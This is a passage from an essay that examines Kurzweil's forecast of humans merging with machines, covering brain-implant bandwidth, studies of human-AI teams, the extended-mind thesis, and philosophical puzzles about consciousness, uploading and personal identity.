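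His argument also corrects Zheng and Meister on one point. A slow message may still need many electrodes, because the relevant activity is noisy and spread over many cells. Card's participant needed 256 to produce 5 bits per second. Jiang grants that a faster inner stream of plans or ideas might exist, since every measurement so far has passed through a natural body.

*From a surgeon's stroke to a third hemisphere* also criticises the assumption that more data will bring more ability. It describes a retired surgeon who had a stroke and wants above all to talk effortlessly to his family again. When the researchers asked whether he would accept superhuman abilities as well, he cheerfully said yes.

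Bits per second are a poor measure of intelligence. A typical chess position allows about 30 legal moves, so choosing one conveys at most 5 bits, whether the player is a beginner or a world champion. An implant that gave people much better ideas would make them superhuman even if they still produced only Zheng and Meister's 10 bits per second. The implant would have to carry information into and out of the thinking itself. The two halves of the brain do this through about 200 million nerve fibres, and together they produce one stream of behaviour at the same 10 bits per second.

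That comparison is the best support for Kurzweil's plan to add artificial neurons to the cortex. But the two halves develop together, which may be why Vinge suspected that electrodes would have to be present while the brain was forming. No experiment has shown that an adult brain can use an artificial extension in this way. Zheng and Meister's estimate is therefore strong evidence against Musk's reason for wanting an implant, but much weaker evidence against Kurzweil's.

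### People working with AI and no implant

A slow link is enough to use a capable AI. In October 2026, according to a separate Tesla Mag report, a Neuralink participant who had lost his speech could think "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and an AI agent would carry it out on his computer. He needed the implant because he could not speak, but anyone else can give the same instruction aloud, so people without implants can show what a partnership with AI achieves. The stricter test is whether the pair outperforms the better of the two working alone, because otherwise the person adds nothing.

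In one of the newest large trials, Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what the condition might be and how urgently to seek help. When language models were given the full descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than a control group who used whatever they normally would. Users often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the model's answer. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

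Ethan Goh and colleagues (2025) tested 92 physicians on difficult decisions about patient care. Those who could use GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only conventional resources, but roughly the same as GPT-4 on its own.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) conducted a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, human-AI pairs did better than the person alone but worse than the better partner alone. The results depended on whether the person or the AI was better alone. In one experiment on classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 90 per cent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. People who are good at a task apparently also know when to trust the machine. Pairs did better at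 creating things, such as text, than at making decisions, though only about a tenth of the results concerned creative tasks.

Chess shows how the value of a human partner can change as machines improve. By 2005 some tournaments admitted teams of a human and a computer, as Vinge had proposed. Two amateurs with three ordinary computers won one that year against grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs won because they were better at directing their programs. For a while, a well-organised team could beat both the best people and the best machines. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner can add little.

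If that pattern is general, people and machines are better together only while the person still knows something the machine does not. That may stay true for much longer in medicine, management or research than in chess, because those tasks have no fixed rules and their results are hard to score. The experiments in the meta-analysis predate mid-2023, and repeating them with current systems might show that the AI is now the stronger partner more often.

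People can also learn from machines and then perform better without them. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play hardly changed for decades, then rose after programs began to beat the best humans, and the players also made more original moves. Having learned from the programs, they were more skilled than earlier champions, although still far weaker than the programs.

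### Are we cyborgs already?

In *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), the philosopher Andy Clark argues that human brains are unusually good at building outside tools into the way they work, and that writing, watches and phones have made us cyborgs without any surgery. In his view, whether a tool is part of us depends on how reliably and fluently we use it, not on whether it is inside the skull.

Clark and David Chalmers had defended the underlying idea in *The Extended Mind* (1998). In their example, Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so his belief about the address is partly in the notebook. They add that Otto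 must have the notebook constantly to hand, be able to consult it easily and trust what he finds there. They are less sure about a fourth condition, that he must have accepted each entry in the past.

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that a tool can affect thinking constantly without being part of it, as glasses affect what we see without seeing anything. Even on Clark's terms, an AI system is hard to count as part of its user's mind. Otto wrote his notebook himself, while a language model gives answers that its user has never considered. A model that the user has to question, doubt and check is more like a colleague than a memory. People in Bean's trial always had a model available but still made little use of what it could do.

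Clark's view removes an obstacle for Kurzweil. If the skull is not a special boundary, an implant would continue a process that began with writing, and the merger with machines can start without nanorobots. But the same view makes the word "cyborg" useless for forecasting. If everyone with a notebook is a cyborg, people became cyborgs thousands of years ago, and the change cannot be predicted for 2045.

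The remaining forecast is that people will become *superhuman*, and here the tests matter more than the philosophy. If Clark is right, anyone with a phone already plays chess better than every unaided human and is a superhuman cyborg at chess, rather than an ordinary player using a strong machine. The moves are the same either way, so the distinction matters only when a judge has to decide whether to credit the skill to the person.

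### Will separate AI get there first?

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom accepts that enhanced people are possible but argues that implants are an unlikely route to minds far beyond ours. Surgery risks infection and bleeding, and a healthy person has little reason to accept those risks when a screen and keyboard provide most of the benefit. The eye already takes in about ten million bits per second, which specialised parts of the brain interpret. The slow part is making sense of the information, and an implant that delivered data faster would not speed that up.

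He also doubts that people could download knowledge or send thoughts directly to each other, because brains do not store ideas in a common format. The evidence is mixed. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites a study that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of a common noun such as "penguin" among 100 people. It also cites one in which speakers of English, Chinese and French showed activity in a common conceptual space when they heard the same story. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports Neuralink's claim that it moved a decoding model for cursor control from one participant to another, left 99 per cent of it unchanged and still beat the second participant's existing decoder. So brains may have enough in common for software to translate between them. However, moving a cursor is much simpler than sharing an idea,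 and a translator that had to learn every user's concepts would need to be a very capable AI.

Bostrom argues more generally that biology limits how far a brain can be enhanced. Digital minds can run on faster components, fill a warehouse and copy themselves, whereas an enhanced brain still has to fit in a head and run on about 20 watts. Biological methods such as selecting embryos might produce people somewhat cleverer than anyone alive, but each generation takes about two decades to grow up. Cleverer people would also presumably use part of their ability to build AI sooner.

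The evidence of 2026 favours Bostrom on the order of events. AI systems have gone from failing at simple arithmetic to doing research mathematics in a few years, while speech implants have gone from 62 words a minute in one patient to 56 words a minute, with greater accuracy, in another.

The best defense of the cyborg forecast is that people need not become superhuman before machines do. Kurzweil's forecast already assumes Bostrom's order of events, because it relies on superhuman AI to design the connection. An enhanced person also needs only to exceed unaided humans to count as superhuman, and could do so while remaining far behind the machines. A ban on advanced AI might give Vinge's modest kind of enhancement, with better interfaces and teamwork, another chance. It would not help Kurzweil's kind, because it would also ban the AI needed to design his implants.

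This answer makes the cyborg possible, but the human part may contribute little. If separate AI is already far ahead by the time brains can be linked to computers, the person joins as the weaker partner, like the human in a modern human-computer chess team. At the ratio of machine to human computing that Kurzweil forecasts for 2045, the living brain would supply less than a millionth of the computing, and his merged human would differ from Bostrom's separate AI mainly in being connected to a person.

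## What a merger assumes about minds and persons

If machines do nearly all the computing in a merged mind, it matters whether the artificial part feels anything and whether it is part of the same person who asked for the connection. Engineers can link a brain to a computer, and examiners can test the person's abilities, without answering either question. Kurzweil's claim that *we* will become superintelligent depends on both answers.

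### Functionalism and patternism

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in producing thought and behaviour, regardless of its material. For a functionalist, pain is the state that injury causes and that leads to distress and efforts to get away, so a silicon system with a state that played the same role would be in pain too. Patternism is the view that a person is a pattern of information and survives wherever that pattern continues.

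Someone can accept either view without the other. A functionalist may think that a perfect electronic copy of you would be conscious but a different person. A patternist who hopes to enjoy life in a computer also needs functionalism, because otherwise the pattern would continue without being conscious.

Kurzweil relies on functionalism when he counts artificial neurons in remote computers as part of a person's thinking, and on patternism when he says that the person is still there afterwards. As Fisher and Severini note, he calls patternism his basic metaphysical position in his 2005 book. In *Future Minds*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2008) quotes his main argument for it, that the body constantly replaces its molecules. Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. Hans Moravec argues similarly. According to *Pattern Identity*, a critical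 essay in The Anarchist Library, he contrasts "pattern-identity" with "body-identity", the idea that a person is the substance of the body, and his strongest argument is the turnover of cells and molecules.

The turnover argument supports less than Kurzweil and Moravec need. Kurzweil writes that neurons change all their molecules within a month. That claim is too strong, because researchers who dated the DNA in neurons of the human cortex found it to be about as old as the person. Where the atoms do change, the body replaces them a few at a time while the organ keeps working. This is a good reason to think people survive a gradual change of matter, but a much weaker reason to think they survive when a machine scans them and rebuilds them elsewhere.

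Patternists also need to specify how much detail the pattern includes. In *AI's New Promise*, Proudfoot and Copeland (2012) say that no one knows whether a scanner should capture neurons, cells, atoms or something smaller. If the pattern includes every atom, nobody survives taking a breath, because breathing changes the body's atoms, but if it includes only a general character and outlook, two similar people might share it.

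### Would the artificial part feel anything?

John Searle published the best-known objection to functionalism in 1980. The AI researcher Roger Schank had a company that claimed its programs understood a sentence just as a person does, and Proudfoot and Copeland say that this confidence provoked Searle's reply. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of rules. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and the man matches the shapes of the characters against his rules and passes out other characters. Readers outside take these for the answers of a native speaker, but the man understands none of the Chinese. A computer running a program also only follows rules about shapes, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, and that a simulated mind is not a mind, just as a simulated storm is not wet.

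Functionalists usually reply that the man is only a part, and that the whole system of man, rules and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, and would still not understand Chinese. His critics then say that the man's head would contain a second mind whose knowledge he could not access. Each side finds the other's conclusion absurd, and the thought experiment alone does not settle which is right.

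Chalmers has a better argument for the functionalist side. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), an excerpt from his 2010 paper on the singularity, he accepts that a simulated storm is not wet but points out that a simulated computer is a computer. Some properties depend on material and others on organisation, so the question is which kind consciousness is. He imagines tiny devices in the brain that each attach to a single neuron, learn to imitate it exactly, and then replace it. Since every replacement sends the same signals as the original, the patient behaves as before and still reports being conscious. Chalmers considers three things that might happen to the patient's experience as more neurons are replaced.

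- It might vanish suddenly. Then at some point replacing a single neuron, or a fragment of one, would turn full consciousness into none, which he finds extremely unlikely.
- It might fade. Then the patient might see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that the roses are red, and would be badly mistaken about their own experience without being confused in any other way.
- It might stay as it was throughout. Chalmers thinks this is by far the most plausible outcome, and infers that a complete electronic replacement would be conscious too.

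He had already argued in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) that the experiences would also be of the same kind.

Searle had considered a similar operation in his 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. In one version the patient is going blind and wants to say so, but hears their own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers can answer that a horrified thought would need some difference in the brain's activity, and by assumption there is none. But the same assumption guarantees that the patient will say the same words whether or not any experience remains, so the doctors can't learn from those words whether it does. Chalmers admits that there is no "consciousness meter", and expects that people will be persuaded mostly by meeting friends who have had part of the operation and seem normal.

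The argument also starts from a perfect imitation. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only living tissue to have the necessary organisation. In that case a sufficiently good copy would be conscious, but nobody could build one from non-living material.

Searle's objection applies less to a cyborg than to an uploaded mind, because the cyborg's own neurons still do some of the understanding. If Searle is right, the artificial extension would feed results into a conscious brain as a pocket calculator does, only faster and from inside the head. The cyborg could score higher than any unaided person. But Kurzweil promises thought more abstract than we can now imagine, and most of the processing meant to produce it would happen in machinery that has no thoughts of its own.

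### If one copy is me, so are two

Suppose the artificial part is conscious and keeps working after the living brain dies. Software is easy to copy, and copying is the most serious problem for patternism. Proudfoot and Copeland imagine a company that promises to run your upload after your death and mistakenly starts the back-up as well. A year later, upload A has a robot body and sells life insurance in Slough, while upload B runs on a mainframe in an ashram in Pondicherry and is a famous astrologer.

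1. Anything that continues your pattern is you.
2. Upload A continues your pattern, so A is you.
3. Upload B continues your pattern, so B is you.
4. Things identical to the same thing are identical to each other, so A is B.
5. A is in Slough and B is in Pondicherry, and one person cannot live both lives at once, so A is not B.

Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other. The reasoning in between is ordinary logic, so the natural step to give up is the first, patternism.

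A company's promise never to run two copies would not help much, because upload B is the same program whether or not A is running. If B is a mere copy while A exists, it is hard to see how switching A off could turn B into you. Chalmers makes the point with a man called Dave, whose brain a machine scans without harming it. The living man, BioDave, keeps Dave's house and friends, and the upload, DigiDave, seems to be a new individual who resembles him. If DigiDave is not Dave in this case, a scanner that destroyed the brain would not make him Dave either, since it would only remove the other claimant.

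Moravec accepted that patternism allows duplicates. He imagined sending a copy of your mind to a robot on a neutron star, which would leave two versions of you with different memories of the trip, and he proposed merging the memories afterwards. But even after the merger, there would still have been two of you during the trip.

Kurzweil has suggested a test for whether an upload is the original person: a judge questions it and tries to tell it from the original. Proudfoot and Copeland reply that an actor could spend ten years studying Kurzweil, be uploaded, and pass the test. The test measures resemblance, and A and B would both pass it.

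Physics might prevent the problem from arising. Quantum mechanics does not allow anyone to make an exact copy of an unknown quantum state. Scott Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) argues that whether this limits the scanning and copying of brains is a large unsolved scientific question. If the details that matter cannot be copied, nobody could duplicate you or upload you. If a coarser copy is good enough, the duplication argument applies in full.

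### Survival without identity, and identity by degrees

One reply to the argument is that you survive as whatever continues you most closely. BioDave is Dave while he lives, and DigiDave is Dave if BioDave is gone. This avoids the contradiction, but it makes your survival depend on events elsewhere. For example, whether an upload is you could depend on whether a technician in another city had turned off a machine.

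The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed giving up the idea that identity is what matters. In one of his thought experiments, surgeons transplant each half of his brain into a different brother. He thought the question of which brother would be him had no true answer, and that this did not matter much because his memories, intentions and character would continue in both. Proudfoot examines this proposal in her chapter on techno-supernaturalism. It removes the contradiction but changes the futurist's promise, because the customer dies and somebody very similar carries on. Parfit thought this difference mattered little, but a customer who paid for immortality might disagree.

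*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* uses Parfit's ideas to argue that the view of personal identity on which people could become posthuman undermines their usual reason for wanting to merge. People who want to become posthuman usually want to be there to enjoy it, which makes sense only if identity is a further fact beyond physical and psychological patterns. But their reasons for thinking they can become posthuman make sense only if identity is nothing more than those patterns.

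Another response is to treat a person as a type, as a novel is, with many printed copies. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object of this kind, in which case a person could have as many instances as a book has copies. The main theories of personal identity, however, assume that a mind is a particular thing. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, is more hopeful, and argues that uploading loses the individual copy but preserves the type, which may be an acceptable loss. An author may be glad that a novel survives the destruction of some copies, but it is less clear that a person who is lost in uploading should be glad that their type survives.

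Proudfoot also considers whether identity might be vague, using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. On one common rule, upload A must be upload B at least to the degree that A is you, plus the degree that B is you, minus 1. If each upload is you to degree 0.5, the minimum is 0, so A and B can be entirely different people without contradiction. If each is you to degree 0.9, they must be each other to at least degree 0.8, which does not fit their separate lives. The rule would even allow a thousand unconnected uploads, each of them you to degree 0.5. This is consistent, but it offers little guidance to somebody deciding whether to be uploaded.

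Proudfoot finds problems with each interpretation she examines. But she and Copeland prefer to look for a stronger notion of indeterminate identity, under which it could be true that something identical to your mind still exists.

### Heylighen's reply

Francis Heylighen, who shares Proudfoot's doubts about resurrection by software, calls this "analytic nitpicking". He thinks that personal identity, like almost every concept, is vague and shifts with time and context, so a rule such as "if A = B and B = C, then A = C" should not govern it. He also complains that philosophers' distinctions make no practical difference that a scientist could detect. Nearly every atom, belief and feeling in him has changed since childhood, but he considers himself the same person because the rough outline of his body and personality has continued throughout. A person whom an AI recreated decades after death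 would lack that continuity, and also the body and surroundings that Heylighen considers part of having a mind.

Heylighen is right that no examination of an upload would reveal whether it was the original. That is a reason to class the question as metaphysical, but it still matters in practice. If BioDave and DigiDave both claimed Dave's house, a court would have to choose between them. A patient asked to consent to destructive scanning would want to know whether it was a treatment or death. Heylighen himself distinguishes continuous replacement from later re-creation, though nobody could tell which process had produced a person by questioning them.

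But his own criterion is the most useful one for cyborgs. He allows that electronic parts could gradually replace the body's, as long as the person could still sense and act on the world at least as richly as before.

### One neuron at a time, or all at once

Chalmers applies the same gradual procedure to identity. Suppose devices replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month. After one month it seems obvious that he is still Dave. If no single month ends his life, he is still Dave after 100 months, when none of the original brain is left. Chalmers is unsure whether destructive scanning preserves a person, but is fairly confident that gradual replacement would.

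Schneider uses almost the same case to reach the opposite conclusion. She first argues that a copy of you built by a machine on another planet is not you, since you might have stayed alive on Earth. A patient whose neurons have all been replaced by artificial ones is also made entirely of new matter, and so seems to be a replica too. Yet when only 1 per cent of the neurons had been replaced, the patient was plainly the original. The original must then have become a replica at some percentage, but it is absurd to suppose that a few cells could make the difference. She infers that something is deeply wrong with patternism.

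Her conclusion is too narrow. The same puzzle arises for anyone who thinks that 1 per cent is harmless and 100 per cent is fatal, including people who identify the person with the living brain. It resembles the old puzzle of how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, which most people answer by accepting borderline cases. The fuzzy rule accepts them here too. If each month's patient is last month's patient to degree 0.99, the guaranteed minimum degree of identity with the original patient falls by 0.01 a month and reaches 0 after 100 months.

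Some writers on uploading think that gradual replacement has no advantage over destructive scanning. If replacing 1 per cent of neurons a month is safe, 1 per cent a minute should be too, and then 1 per cent a second. At the limit, every neuron is replaced at once, which is hard to distinguish from destroying a brain and building a copy. They conclude that people survive both procedures or neither. To resist this, a defender of gradual replacement has to explain why speed matters. The philosopher Barry Dainton argues that survival depends on an unbroken stream of consciousness, or the capacity for one, which gradual replacement preserves but destructive scanning does not.

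Even replacing neurons slowly can produce two people with a claim to be the original patient. A surgeon could save each neuron that came out and reassemble them all in another skull. One person would then have the continuous history, and the other would have the original brain.

Kurzweil's position has moved towards continuity. According to Mind Matters (2025), the thought experiment about "You" and "You 2" in his 2024 book suggests that a copy probably isn't you, while gradual replacement would preserve you. If so, the article is right that identity cannot consist of the pattern alone, since both procedures keep the pattern perfectly. It proposes that identity also requires a soul, but Dainton's stream of consciousness or Heylighen's bodily continuity would explain the difference without one.

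The table shows what the main theories imply for three procedures. Only the procedure in the first column is needed for a superhuman cyborg.

| What a person is | Circuits added to a living brain | Every neuron replaced gradually | Brain destroyed and rebuilt in software |
|---|---|---|---|
| A living body or brain | Survives | Dies at some point | Dies |
| A pattern | Survives if the pattern does not change too sharply | Survives | Survives, but so might a second copy |
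| Whatever continues you most closely | Survives | Survives | Survives if nothing closer is left |
| A soul | Depends on whether the soul stays | Depends on whether the soul stays | Depends on whether the soul moves |
| Nothing lasting; there is no self | Nobody to lose | Nobody to lose | Nobody to lose |

### Can an improvement end the person it improves?

Adding circuits looks safe on most of these theories, but Schneider warns that it may not be safe on patternism. An enhancement is meant to change the pattern, and a large enough change would produce a different person. Transhumanists therefore need to explain which changes a person survives. Without that explanation, she writes, their programme may be "the technophile's alluring path to suicide".

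Schneider draws on a problem that the philosopher Thomas Reid raised in 1785. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard, becomes a brave young officer, and ends up a general. The officer remembers the flogging, and the general remembers being the officer but has forgotten the flogging. If shared memory makes someone the same person, the boy is the officer and the officer is the general, but the boy is not the general. Patternists can repair this by requiring only a chain of overlapping memories. Schneider suggests a further refinement, that an enhancement is safe if it changes the brain much as the brain changes naturally. But the enhancements that transhumanists want most are nothing like natural change. Her examples are a memory chip for a law student and a new sense such as echolocation.

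Kevin Warwick's 2002 experiment bears on the second of her examples. He could sense distance by ultrasound for a while, and nobody thinks he died and was replaced by someone else. One extra sense is evidently not enough to end a person's existence. Kurzweil forecasts a far greater change, and most people who worry about it worry about its size, as Vinge did.

The warning matters most to healthy people, whom Kurzweil's "we" must include. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that replacing her neurons would preserve her. By her own estimate, even a technically perfect operation then carries a 30 per cent risk of death. She might accept that risk if she were dying, but she would hardly accept it at thirty to think faster. Adding circuits without replacing her neurons would be much less risky in this respect, but it would also offer less of the promised freedom from a body that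 ages.

### Roden and the limits of foresight

The philosopher David Roden avoids these puzzles in *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013) by defining posthumans without reference to identity or to any human essence. He starts from what he calls the Wide Human, the worldwide network of people and the things interdependent with them, such as languages, cities, farm animals, telephones and toothbrushes. A posthuman is something descended from this network that has left it because of technical changes and can function and reproduce on its own, or a descendant of such a being. He uses "descended" broadly, to cover edited children, uploads and AI systems. On this view, becoming posthuman is like one species splitting into two, and requires no particular gain in intelligence.

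Roden thinks nobody can predict what posthumans would be like. Many technologies might cause a disconnection, and he holds that the only sure proof that a technology is feasible is a working model. He also thinks it plausible that a disconnection would be emergent, meaning that nobody could work out the result from the starting conditions without letting the process run. In *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, an abstract of the argument, he adds that a simulation good enough to predict the result might itself be powerful enough to start a singularity. He does not think posthumans must remain beyond understanding, since people might study them once they existed, perhaps with the help of beings that could think in both human and posthuman ways.

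Forecasters do not usually need a working model. In 1940, more than two years before the first nuclear reactor ran, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a uranium bomb was feasible. Nobody had measured how readily uranium-235 splits when fast neutrons hit it, so they inferred a value from theory, and it was far too high. But they had a theory of fission to reason from, and nobody has a comparable theory of posthuman minds. Roden's claim is therefore reasonable about what posthumans would be like, but weaker about whether some technology will arrive.

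Roden's thesis does little to weaken a forecast about cyborgs. An implanted adult in 2045 would still rely on surgeons, electricity and remote computers that other people maintain, so she would remain inside the Wide Human however high her scores. A million-fold gain does not by itself imply that anyone leaves it. The thesis is a much stronger objection to predictions about how the new minds will live and what they will want. Futurists promise them surpassing bliss, and Tipler and Steinhart expect them to be kind enough to resurrect us, but on Roden's view these are guesses.

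He describes one possibility that would disrupt even a well-designed test. Future minds might share a rich way of thinking without language and lose the ability to hold beliefs that a sentence can express. They could no longer take a written test, and a judge who had fixed the questions in advance might record a failure. Including some tests that depend on results, such as designing a working machine, would help guard against this.

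### The three claims without patternism

Patternism bears very unequally on the claims about capability, date and the person.

| Claim | If patternism is false | If functionalism is false |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: merged minds will be vastly more able | Stands | Stands for performance on tests, not for richer experience |
| Date: by 2045 | Stands | Stands |
| Person: those minds will be us | Fails for copies, and may hold while the living brain lasts | Fails once the living brain is gone |

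The claim about capability requires very little metaphysics. It assumes that physical changes to a brain can change what a person can do, as when someone drinks coffee, and that a machine can produce outputs that help. Neither Searle's Chinese room nor the duplicate in Pondicherry counts against the second assumption. When a merger would happen depends on engineering, money and regulation.

The claim about the person covers two situations. In the first, a woman's neurons keep working beside an artificial cortex. She can reasonably say "we" about herself and her earlier self, whichever theory of persons is true, unless the change is so large that Schneider's warning applies. In the second, her neurons die and the artificial part continues. Whether she survives then depends on patternism or on some theory of continuity that Kurzweil has not worked out. His millions-to-one ratio makes the second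 situation more important, because he expects her neurons, the part that is certainly hers, to matter least. Much of the merger's appeal also comes from the prospect of living on after the body fails, which arises only in the second situation.

Philosophy could still affect the date indirectly. The third question for a judge in 2045 was whether at least a million people would be living with a device connected to their brains, and people who believed the procedure would kill them would not volunteer. Chalmers expects these doubts to fade once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave as they did before. If he is right, the merger could become common without anyone showing that a person survives it.
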